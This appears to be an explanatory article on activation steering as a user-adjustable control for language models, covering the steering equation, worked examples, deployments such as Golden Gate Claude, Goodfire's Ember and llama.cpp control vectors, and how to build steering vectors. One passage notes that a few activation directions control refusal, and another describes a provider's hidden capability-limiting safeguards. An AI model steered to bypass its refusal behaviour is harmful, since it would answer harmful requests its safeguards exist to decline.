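# Activation steering as a user-facing control for language models

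## How activation steering works and who can hold the control

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. The list represents a trait, such as warmth, formality or caution. The method doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Another number controls the strength of the effect, and a company could let users adjust it with a slider. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, built such a control for everyday planning. When asked where to eat dinner, the chatbot suggested high-end Michelin restaurants at +100, towards luxury, and casual chains at −100, towards budget.

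### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" an even lower one. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token reply takes about 300 runs.

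Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part works on each token alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total in the vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

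An activation is the list of numbers in that stream at one layer for one token. According to Elhage and colleagues, the list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. A function called softmax then turns scores into probabilities: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. A formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) covers the whole step:

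p = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the final vector, LN is a rescaling that keeps its size in check, and W is the table.

Each layer adds to the stream, so information stays there unless a later layer actively removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. If someone adds a vector at layer 15, it therefore reaches layer 16 and the layers after it, mixed with whatever the model has computed.

### The steering equation

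The addition itself is one line:

h' = h + αv

In this equation, h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector (a list of the same length), α is the steering strength, and h' is what the next layer receives. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the same equation with layer and position labels on h but not on v or α, because h differs from token to token while v and α stay the same. A positive α strengthens the trait, a negative α weakens it, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

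Suppose activations had only three numbers, and let h = (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 2. Then αv is (0, 2, 0), and adding it to h gives h' = (1.0, 2.5, −0.2), which differs from h only in the second number.

Now suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the vocabulary holds two words, "fine" and "delicious". Let the row for "fine" be (1, 0, 0), so that its score is the first number of the activation, and the row for "delicious" be (0, 1, 0), so that its score is the second. Before steering the scores are 1.0 and 0.5. Softmax gives "delicious" e^0.5 / (e^1.0 + e^0.5), or 38%. After steering the scores are 1.0 and 2.5, and "delicious" rises to 82%. Other strengths give these values:

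| Strength α | Score of "fine" | Score of "delicious" | Probability of "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 8% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 97% |

Going from 0 to 2 adds 44 percentage points, but going from 2 to 4 adds only 15, so equal steps on a slider may not feel equal, even in a model this simple.

The example leaves out the rescaling step and places the addition right before the readout. In practice, the vector is usually added at a middle layer, and many later layers process the result before the model produces a word. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* that the effect of a fixed vector therefore depends on the activation it is added to and on what the later layers do with it.

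Increasing the steering strength does not always produce more of the same trait. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt designed the vector to behave this way, so the result does not show that an ordinary tone vector would do the same. But nothing in the equation rules it out, so whoever offers a slider has to test strengths across its whole range. Researchers look for a functional range, the strengths that change the behavior without making the answers worse.

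The strength α also has no common unit. Lu and colleagues multiply it by the length of the current activation, so the same α adds a larger vector to a longer activation. The toy activation has length 1.14, so under their rule a strength of 2 would add 2.27 to the second number instead of 2. Strengths from two papers are comparable only if both papers scale the vector in the same way.

### Origin in activation addition

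Steering by adding vectors started with image generators. In the 2010s, researchers found that shifting a picture along a "smile" direction produced a smiling face. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model, but each vector needed its own run of gradient descent, the step-by-step optimization also used to train models.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the optimization. Their method, activation addition, runs the model once on the prompt "Love" and once on the prompt "Hate", records the activations at one layer each time and subtracts the second from the first. The difference is the steering vector. They multiply it by a coefficient, usually below 15, and add it while the model processes the user's text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with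 an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". (They chose the most striking of three attempts for such demonstrations.)

Their test with a wedding vector is better evidence because they counted the results. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with activations of 1,600 numbers, steering at the best layer made more than 90% of the continuations mention weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect was present from the first layer, peaked at layer 6 and then declined. On ordinary web text, the tokens whose probability rose most were mainly wedding words, the same effect as in the toy example but in a full-scale model.

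An early version of the paper also reported the best results so far at reducing toxic text and turning negative reviews positive. A later version withdrew this claim because stronger methods had appeared and steering made the text noticeably less fluent. The case for steering as a useful control rests instead on its adjustable strength. Turner and colleagues pointed out that a coefficient can take intermediate values, whereas a word is either in a prompt or not.

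Most later methods compute v by averaging over many contrast pairs (matched examples with and without the trait) rather than subtracting a single pair of prompts. Many current systems also add the vector at every token of the reply, whereas Turner and colleagues added it at a few positions near the start of the text.

### Ready-made directions from sparse autoencoders

A steering vector can also come from a catalog of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many, where each feature is a direction that can serve as v. For Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs with about 65,000 features per layer, of which 50 or 100 are active for any one token. To label a feature, researchers typically collect the texts in which it is most active and ask a language model to describe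 what the texts have in common. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. They warn that the set is incomplete, and about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Steering with a feature can follow the equation above. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, subtracting a Chinese-language feature kept a reply to an English prompt from drifting into Chinese. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) instead clamps the feature, which means holding its activity at a set value. A model's own neurons can also serve as a catalog and need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found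 that single neurons steer about as well as trained methods.

### What steering changes and what other methods change

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's possible behaviors to a landscape and each reply to a path through it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt moves the starting point, and steering bends the path. A fourth tool, a separate classifier, changes none of these but blocks some replies from reaching the user.

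| Method | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | The weights |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a small set of added weights | The input text |
| Steering | The activations, while the model runs | The weights and the input text |
| Blocking classifier | Whether a request or reply gets through | The model and everything inside it |

Prompting and fine-tuning also change a model's activations, since every change in output has to pass through them. With steering, someone changes the activations directly and can stop at the next token. Ostermann and colleagues therefore see steering as suited to temporary or conditional changes, and fine-tuning to global and lasting ones. In conditional steering, the system adds the vector only when the model's activations pass a test.

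Steering and fine-tuning overlap more than the table suggests. Adding the same αv at one layer for every token has the same effect as changing a constant in that layer, which a provider could store with the weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) examined a case where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had rewritten some of a small Qwen model's weights to make it better at mathematics. It found that the rewrite was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the current activations. In a product, α can differ from one request to the next, while stored weights give everyone the same setting.

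### Refusal

Refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, matters more than most traits when a company decides who may steer. Steering can change it, as it can other behaviors. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found features that push Qwen3 models towards refusing. Work that Ostermann and colleagues review suggests a small number of directions in activation space can control refusal across prompts and languages.

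Measuring a model's refusal behavior takes two sets of test requests. The first contains harmful requests, and the share that the model answers is its harmful-compliance rate. A model that answers 12 of 200 harmful requests has a rate of 6%. The second set contains harmless requests, preferably ones that look alarming, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Declining one of these is a false refusal. Both measures are needed because a model that declined every request would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero.

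Evaluators also need a way to decide which replies count as refusals. Searching for phrases like "I can't help with that" is easy, but it misclassifies a reply that apologizes and then gives the instructions anyway. Human raters or a second language model can catch such cases, but they require more resources and make errors of their own. Strong steering can also turn the output into nonsense, which a crude count would record as compliance because it isn't a refusal.

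### Provider, developer and end user

The provider, the developer or the end user can hold the control. The provider runs the model, the developer builds a product on it, such as an app for practicing Spanish, and the end user types into that app. One company can be both provider and developer, as when an AI company runs its own chatbot. A developer who downloads an open model and runs it on rented machines is also a provider.

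Only the party that runs the model can carry out the addition. Turner and colleagues noted in 2023 that the interfaces through which developers reach hosted models generally did not expose activations. Bo and colleagues ran into the same limit and had to leave out closed models. They worked with five open ones of 1.6 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A provider could still offer steering without exposing any activations, by accepting a value of α along with each request and doing the addition on its own servers. How much of the equation it hands over is then a choice, with roughly four levels:

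1. Fixed presets. The provider chooses v and a few values of α and gives each combination a name, such as "warm" or "brief". The user picks a name and never sees a number.

2. A bounded slider. The provider still chooses v, but the user sets α between two limits, which should lie inside the functional range.

3. A searchable list of features. The user chooses v as well, from directions that the provider has labeled. For Qwen3-8B the list could run to about 2.4 million entries across the 36 layers, more than anyone will test by hand.

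4. Vectors supplied by the user. The user sends in v itself, which for Qwen3-8B means 4,096 numbers with no label attached. The provider can cap the vector's length, but has to run the model to find out what it does.

Opportunities for deliberate misuse increase from the first level to the last. Different parties can also have different levels of control over the same model. A provider might give a developer it has vetted access to the full list of features. The developer could then pick one for the Spanish app and show learners two buttons, "simpler" and "harder".

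## Where steering has reached users since 2024

On May 23, 2024, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Claude*, Anthropic added a steered model called Golden Gate Claude to its public chatbot. Templeton and colleagues had just published the features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic made the steered model by turning up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model was a research demo and stayed online for 24 hours.

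Users reached the demo by clicking a small bridge icon. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison describes asking it for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", after the bridge's "striking orange color". Anthropic had chosen both the feature and its strength, so users could only choose between the steered model and the normal one. The demo showed that a company could serve a steered commercial model to ordinary users. It is weak evidence that people want such a control, because Anthropic had set the strength so high that the bridge came up in answers to almost any question.

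### Goodfire's chat preview and Ember

On September 25, 2024, Goodfire, a startup that studies what happens inside AI models, opened a chat interface for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The interface listed the features that had contributed most to a reply and let the user turn each one up or down, according to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

The preview clamped features instead of adding a fixed amount. In the notation of the steering equation, Goodfire's procedure comes to this:

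h' = h + (s − a)d

In this formula, d is the feature's direction, a is how active the feature already is at the current token, and s is the value the user has set. If a is 0.5 and the user sets s to 3, the system adds 2.5d. If a is already 3, it adds nothing. Goodfire set the maximum for s to the highest activity it had recorded for that feature, and the minimum to the negative of that number. Each control therefore had a scale tied to the feature's normal behavior, which α alone does not provide.

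Some of Goodfire's features worked reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect, and users couldn't tell from the labels which would work. Goodfire suspected this was because the model spreads some concepts over several layers, and the company's SAE covered only layer 19. Turning a behavior up usually took one feature, but suppressing it often took several, because the SAE had found near-duplicates.

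Goodfire was nevertheless confident that steering would be commercially useful. In Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 20, 2024), chief executive Eric Ho imagined a company with ten customer segments that each want a different level of brevity and technical detail. The company could adjust a few features for each user instead of maintaining ten prompts. Users could also set sliders for their own communication preferences, which Ho said prompting alone could not achieve.

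On December 23, 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service that let developers steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire had first removed features it considered harmful. Its *Quickstart* gives three ways to find a feature: searching the labels, comparing two sets of example texts, or describing the desired behavior and letting a tool called Auto Steer pick the features and strengths. Ember also supported conditional steering. In one example, the developer makes the model funnier whenever it talks like a pirate, and stops the reply if the pirate features rise above 0.75. Developers could save their settings to a file and reload them.

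Ember gave developers the steering controls, and end users got only what a developer chose to pass on. Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the organizations using the service. The uses it reported among its early partners were improving scores on safety tests, extracting scientific knowledge from specialized models and studying how models handle personal data, none of which gave consumers a slider.

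By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for studying many kinds of AI models, with the Llama service as an early application. It also released a public image tool, described in its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, that let people edit pictures by changing a model's activations. In February 2026, it added a notice to its older posts saying that the SAE demo and API (the interface for developers' programs) "have been deprecated".

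The notice gives no reason. The same month, Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said on the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that Goodfire had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". Goodfire had previously promised results beyond the reach of prompts. Deng's remark is the closest thing to an explanation, but Deng did not link it to the closure, so the connection is an inference. Deng also said that the eventual product was not yet clear, but that the ability to adapt a model almost in real time was clearly valuable.

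Model size was probably not the obstacle. On the same podcast, Goodfire's Mark Bissell steered Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, while it searched a large codebase for a bug. He switched on a feature for Gen Z slang, and the model soon called the codebase "massive for real" while still using its software tools. Bissell called the setup hacky and fragile, and slang is easy to steer toward. Deng said Goodfire wanted steering to be useful for more than style, but that something like legal reasoning would need much more sophisticated interventions.

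Later in 2026, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said more bluntly in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that too little steering in the Ember demo did nothing and too much produced gibberish. He said steering is good proof that researchers have found a mechanism that matters, but called it "cheating as a solution" because a better model would behave correctly without it. He was promoting Goodfire's next product, Silico, at the time, which gave him a reason to play down Ember. Silico costs $1,000 a month and, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, helps people understand and debug models they are building. Rakuten, one of Ember's first partners, uses Goodfire's methods every day to detect personal information in its customers' queries, which requires reading activations but not changing them.

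### Tools for people who run open models

In January 2025, Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember with a post, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs*, so anyone with suitable hardware can still use them. People who run open models themselves don't depend on a company to keep a steering service running, and their tools have lasted longer.

Hobbyists had instructions for steering models before Golden Gate Claude. In January 2024, Theia Vogel published a guide to making steering vectors, which Vogel called control vectors, from pairs of prompts such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad". According to Willison's *Representation Engineering*, Vogel's examples made Mistral 7B, a small open model, more or less honest, lazy or creative.

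The same year, llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on a user's own computer, added support for control vectors. The manual that Debian distributes lists options for loading a vector, setting its scale and choosing the layers where it applies. A companion program, *cvector-generator*, makes new vectors. This is the most permissive of the four levels of control, since the user supplies v and no provider limits α.

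Volunteers also shared vectors they had made. A 2024 collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers several axes for writing style and storytelling, such as a positive or negative outlook. According to its instructions, a scale of 1.0 is usually enough for one vector, but users may need lower values when they combine several. Applying both ends of an axis at once cancels the effect. One sample command sets an "expansive" vector to 0.25 and a "chaotic" one to 1.5, so the numbers come more from trial and error than from a shared unit.

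For a long time, llama.cpp users could set the scale of a control vector only at startup. In a request listed on Good First Issue, a user complained of having to restart the server and reload the model after every change of scale. The user had written a separate program to work around this, and asked for a way to change the scale while the model was running. In build b8416, the developers added control vector support for Qwen3.5 and the remaining models that lacked it.

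Neuronpedia is a public website where visitors can look up features and steer a hosted model with them, without installing anything. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents Google DeepMind's open SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, points readers to an interactive demo there. The site suits people who want to learn what a feature does, while llama.cpp lets them use a vector in their daily work.

### Tone settings in ChatGPT

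ChatGPT has given far more people a control that looks like steering. In November 2025, OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky to the chatbot's base styles. On December 19, as reported in Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, the company added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Each can be set to More, Default or Less.

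These could be three values of α on a warmth vector, three sentences that OpenAI adds to the prompt, or three versions of a fine-tuned model. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* tells users that the chatbot "will try to follow that style" and explains where to find the menu, but doesn't name the technique.

Some details fit prompting better than steering. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers, compares the built-in personalities to those that developers write into their own instructions. OpenAI also tells users that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override the chosen personality, and that the Friendly style won't add its usual chattiness to a request for code. A model instructed to be friendly can judge when friendliness is out of place, whereas a vector added at every token would also affect the code unless OpenAI made it conditional.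 But the guide doesn't say that the two kinds of personality work in the same way, and fine-tuning could produce the same pattern. The popularity of these menus is therefore no evidence for or against steering, although OpenAI's decision to offer them does show that a large provider thought its users wanted adjustable tone.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic mentioned steering vectors in June 2026, in connection with a control that users could neither see nor adjust. On June 9 it released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with the same weights and more safeguards, went to the public. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 openly passed it to an older model. Anthropic treated requests about frontier language-model development differently, such as requests for help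 with building pretraining pipelines, with the infrastructure for training a model on many machines, or with designing AI chips.

Anthropic described this safeguard in the system card, the safety document released with the model. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserve the original. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". It would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", which trains a small set of added weights. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

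The card did not specify which method was applied to which request. Its phrase "such as" leaves open whether a steering vector was ever applied to a customer's request or was just one of several options. Section 7.6 of Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) doesn't settle this either, because it describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could refer to any of the three methods.

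Anthropic's stated motive was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms.

Objections came within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The critics were people who rarely agree. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes *Interconnects*, called it "appalling" to lose research access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that justifies monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while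 sabotaging everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and power would concentrate further. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared for people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Only some of this was about secrecy, since Howard's argument applies equally to open and hidden restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, took nearly the opposite view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, and that its serious mistake was doing so without telling them.

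Anthropic kept the restriction, but by June 10 it had told reporters that it would make the safeguards visible. It apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden them. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

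This defense has some merit, because attackers can learn which wording to change when a request is openly blocked, but not when the answer is quietly weakened. However, researchers whom the classifier flagged by mistake got no signal either, so the people best placed to report false positives could not have noticed them. Anthropic also warned that the switch might bring users more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

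The card's changelog records the revision on June 11, two days after the release. Anthropic's apps now sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, then the latest Claude Opus model, and showed the user a notice naming the model. For flagged API requests, the API returned a refusal with a reason unless the developer had opted in to an automatic fallback. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Anthropic's page for a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still describes automatically routing flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models.

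Section 7.6 of the revised card reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress", a finding that the public argument mostly overlooked. Anthropic tracked signs of distress in the model's output and activations, and found no increase with the launched safeguards compared with the model without them. This welfare result does not show how much worse the answers became for users.

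### Controls that users hold and controls applied to them

With both Golden Gate Claude and the first Fable 5 safeguard, Anthropic decided what to change and by how much. The public enjoyed Golden Gate Claude but resented the safeguard, and the last column of this table explains much of the difference in reaction.

| Deployment | Who chose the direction | Who set the strength | Did the user know? |
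|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Goodfire's chat preview | The user, from a labeled list | The user, within limits | Yes |
| Ember | The developer | The developer | Only if the developer told them |
| Control vectors in llama.cpp | The user | The user | Yes |
| Fable 5's first safeguard, if it used steering | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not for any particular request |

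A user who holds the control can set α to zero, ask the same question again, and turn the steering down if the steered answer was worse. When the control is hidden, users cannot make this comparison, and a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Fable 5's fallback was visible, so users knew when to look for help elsewhere, though they could not switch it off.

Developers can also apply controls that users don't see. In the same 2024 post where it promised sliders, Goodfire suggested a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects an angry customer. The shop would operate this control, and a polite customer would pay more than an angry one without knowing the control existed.

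## Building the vector behind a control

A company that wants to offer a formality slider first needs a vector for formality. The usual procedure has six steps: define the trait and its opposite, write contrast pairs, record the model's activations on them, compute a direction, choose a layer, and test the result on prompts not used to build it. Mistakes in the first two steps are the hardest to repair because they affect every later step.

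### Choosing a trait with two ends

A slider has one dimension, so the trait needs two ends and a sensible order between them, as with formal to casual or the luxury-to-budget control that Bo and colleagues built. Cuisine doesn't fit, because nobody could sort Thai, Mexican, Italian and Ethiopian food the way most people could sort restaurants by price. A builder could still compute a vector from Thai examples to Italian ones, but Mexican food would land at an arbitrary point along it, and the middle of the slider would be the unsteered model, not a mix of the two cuisines. A menu with one vector per cuisine makes more sense, and asking for the cuisine in the prompt is probably better still.

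Steering vectors are poorly suited to cyclic concepts. Hewitt points to earlier work which found that models represent the days of the week as a ring, so moving in a straight line from Tuesday leaves the ring instead of following it to Wednesday. Vectors are also poorly suited to strict requirements, because they shift the output by degree. A user with a peanut allergy needs no peanuts at all, rather than fewer.

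Broad words such as "professional" also cause problems. "Professional" can mean formal, brief, technical or unemotional, and a single vector built from professional-sounding replies will change all of these together. A user who wants technical detail without stiffness would need separate controls.

Even a trait with two clear ends may be hard to steer, so a builder can't tell from the definition alone how far it will move. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) applied one recipe to several traits and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 100. They reported the strongest effect that kept the replies reasonably coherent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering raised sycophancy (insincere flattery) from 4 to 90, but it raised "evil" only from 0 to 9. In Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy reached 64 and evil only 14. Safety training may explain part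 of this gap, since developers train models hard against malice.

### Writing contrast pairs

A good contrast pair holds everything constant except the trait. If the request is to tell a customer about a late parcel, the formal reply could be "We regret that your parcel is delayed" and the casual one "Sorry, your parcel is running late today". Both have seven words and deliver the same news, so subtracting one reply's activation from the other's removes most of the information about parcels and customers.

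Few builders write hundreds of examples by hand. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that takes a trait's name and a short description and generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviors. The model's replies to these prompts become the examples. Some replies won't show the intended behavior, so Perin and colleagues use a second model to discard those and any that are incoherent.

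Different prompts give different vectors for the same trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven prompt formats on two-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. A formality vector that works is therefore probably not the only one that would.

Short synthetic examples can work better than realistic ones. GPT-6 Astra edited the small Qwen3.5-0.8B model to keep it from getting stuck in loops, and ZhiW found that the edit was a form of steering. To find the direction, Astra generated short synthetic pairs with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than Qwen's own long answers. This is probably because a real looping answer differs from a normal one in many other ways, such as the problem being solved and how far the answer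 gets. The result covers only one behavior in one very small model, but it supports keeping pairs short and narrow.

The examples also have to show the behavior that users want, and a model's description of itself may be a poor substitute. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of extracting a vector across four open models. They applied each vector at the same strength while the model filled in a questionnaire and while it performed a risk-taking task. The directions that changed the model's answers were largely separate from those that changed its actions. If the same is true of formality, pairs such as "I always write formally" and "I keep things casual" could produce a vector that changes what the chatbot says about its style without changing the style itself.

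### Recording activations and taking the difference

The builder runs the model on each request together with its reply and saves the activations at one or more layers. A reply has many tokens, so the builder has to choose which tokens' activations to keep. Contrastive activation addition, a common version of the method, uses only the activations from the last token, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Perin and colleagues average over all the tokens in each reply and then over replies, so a 300-token reply and a 30-token reply count equally.

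The simplest way to get a direction from these records is the difference in means:

v = (1/n) Σ h(formal reply i) − (1/n) Σ h(casual reply i)

Here n is the number of pairs and h is the recorded activation. Because each formal reply has a casual partner, this equals the average of the differences within pairs.

For a small example, let activations have three numbers again. Suppose the first tracks formality, the second the length of the reply and the third its topic. (Real activations have no such tidy labels.)

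| Request | Formal reply | Casual reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline an invitation | (2.0, 0.4, 1.0) | (0.6, 0.2, 1.0) | (1.4, 0.2, 0) |
| Report a late parcel | (1.8, 0.5, −0.6) | (0.2, 0.7, −0.8) | (1.6, −0.2, 0.2) |
| Average | (1.9, 0.45, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.45, 0.1) | (1.5, 0, 0.1) |

The steering vector is (1.5, 0, 0.1). The second number is 0 because the formal reply is slightly longer in the first pair and slightly shorter in the second, so the differences cancel. The 0.1 is a leftover difference in topic, which more pairs would shrink. *Selective Steering* (2026) then divides the vector by its magnitude, here about 1.50, so that vectors for different traits start from the same scale.

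### Pairs that carry a second trait

Now suppose the builder asks a model for formal and casual replies and doesn't check their length. Formal replies often come out longer, so the second number of the two formal replies might be 1.6 and 1.9 instead of 0.4 and 0.5. If the other numbers stay the same, the differences become (1.4, 1.4, 0) and (1.6, 1.2, 0.2), and their average is (1.5, 1.3, 0.1). A slider built on this vector makes replies longer almost as strongly as it makes them formal.

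Adding more pairs of the same kind won't help, because averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. A common quality check won't reveal the problem either. It measures whether the differences within pairs point in similar directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Braun tested 36 sets of questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when these directions were more similar. But in the example, the two clean pairs have a similarity of 0.957, and the two confounded pairs have 0.985. The confounded pairs score higher because they share a difference in length as well as in formality.

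The easiest way to notice that a formality vector also controls length is to count words. The builder generates replies to new prompts at several slider positions and plots their average length. If length rises with formality, the builder should recheck the pairs. A more sensitive test uses a few pairs in which the formal text is shorter than the casual one. For example, a short formal note might be at (2.0, 0.2, 0) and a long casual one at (0.6, 1.9, 0). To score each note, the builder multiplies its numbers by the matching numbers in the steering vector and adds the results. The clean vector gives 3.0 for the formal note and 0.9 for the casual one. The confounded vector gives 3.26 and 3.37, wrongly ranking the casual note as more formal.

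A builder who suspects that length is confounding the vector can also make a separate length vector, from long and short replies in the same style, and compare the two. In the example, the length vector is (0, 1, 0), and its cosine similarity with the confounded vector is 0.65. Subtracting the confounded vector's component along the length vector gives (1.5, 0, 0.1) again. With real activations, rewriting the pairs is safer than subtracting, because the length vector may itself contain something unwanted.

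All of these checks require the builder to guess what the second trait is. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) looks for unknown parts instead. Its method trains a very small SAE, with 16 features, on a collection of steering vectors, then interprets each feature and filters out the weak ones. Between 2 and 7 features passed the filter for each combination of model and layer. One of the parts it found in safety data concerned misinformation campaigns that spread fear and division, which few people would think to check for. Some of the method's benefit comes from the filtering. When vectors drawn at random from the same collection replaced the SAE features, only 13 passed in total, compared with 36, but they still beat plain difference in means in five of seven cases on the paper's measure of concept extraction.

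### Other ways to compute the direction

Difference in means is a good method to start with because it needs no training and has nothing to tune. The alternatives use the same kind of examples differently.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates the probability that an activation came from a formal reply:

P(formal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the probe finds the weights w and the constant b, and w then serves as the steering vector. The probe accounts for how much each number in the activation varies within the two groups, so it can give less weight to a noisy number that difference in means would include. It can also serve as a detector for conditional steering. However, weights that recognize formal text may not produce it when used for steering. If every formal example opens with "Dear", a probe can separate the groups by that word alone. With 4,096 numbers per activation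 and a few hundred examples, many sets of weights will separate the groups perfectly.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. Its advantage is that it shows how well a single axis describes the pairs. If the first component doesn't account for most of the variation, the trait may need to be split. However, a standard PCA routine first subtracts the average difference, which here is the steering vector. For the two clean pairs, this leaves (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1) and its mirror image, so the routine would return a direction dominated by length. Swapping formal and casual in half the pairs fixes this. With the second pair reversed, the first component points along (1.5, 0, 0.1), the same direction as the difference in means. The component has no built-in sign, so the builder still has to check which end is formal.

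With an SAE, the builder runs both sets of replies through it and picks the features that differ most. A score that *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses as a baseline divides the gap between a feature's two averages by the sum of its variances:

score = |average in formal set − average in casual set| / (variance in formal set + variance in casual set)

A feature that averages 3.0 on formal replies and 0.5 on casual ones, with variances of 0.4 and 0.1, scores 5. A feature that averages 2.0 and 1.0, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5, scores 0.5 because its averages are closer together and its values vary more. The builder keeps the highest-scoring features and combines their directions into one vector.

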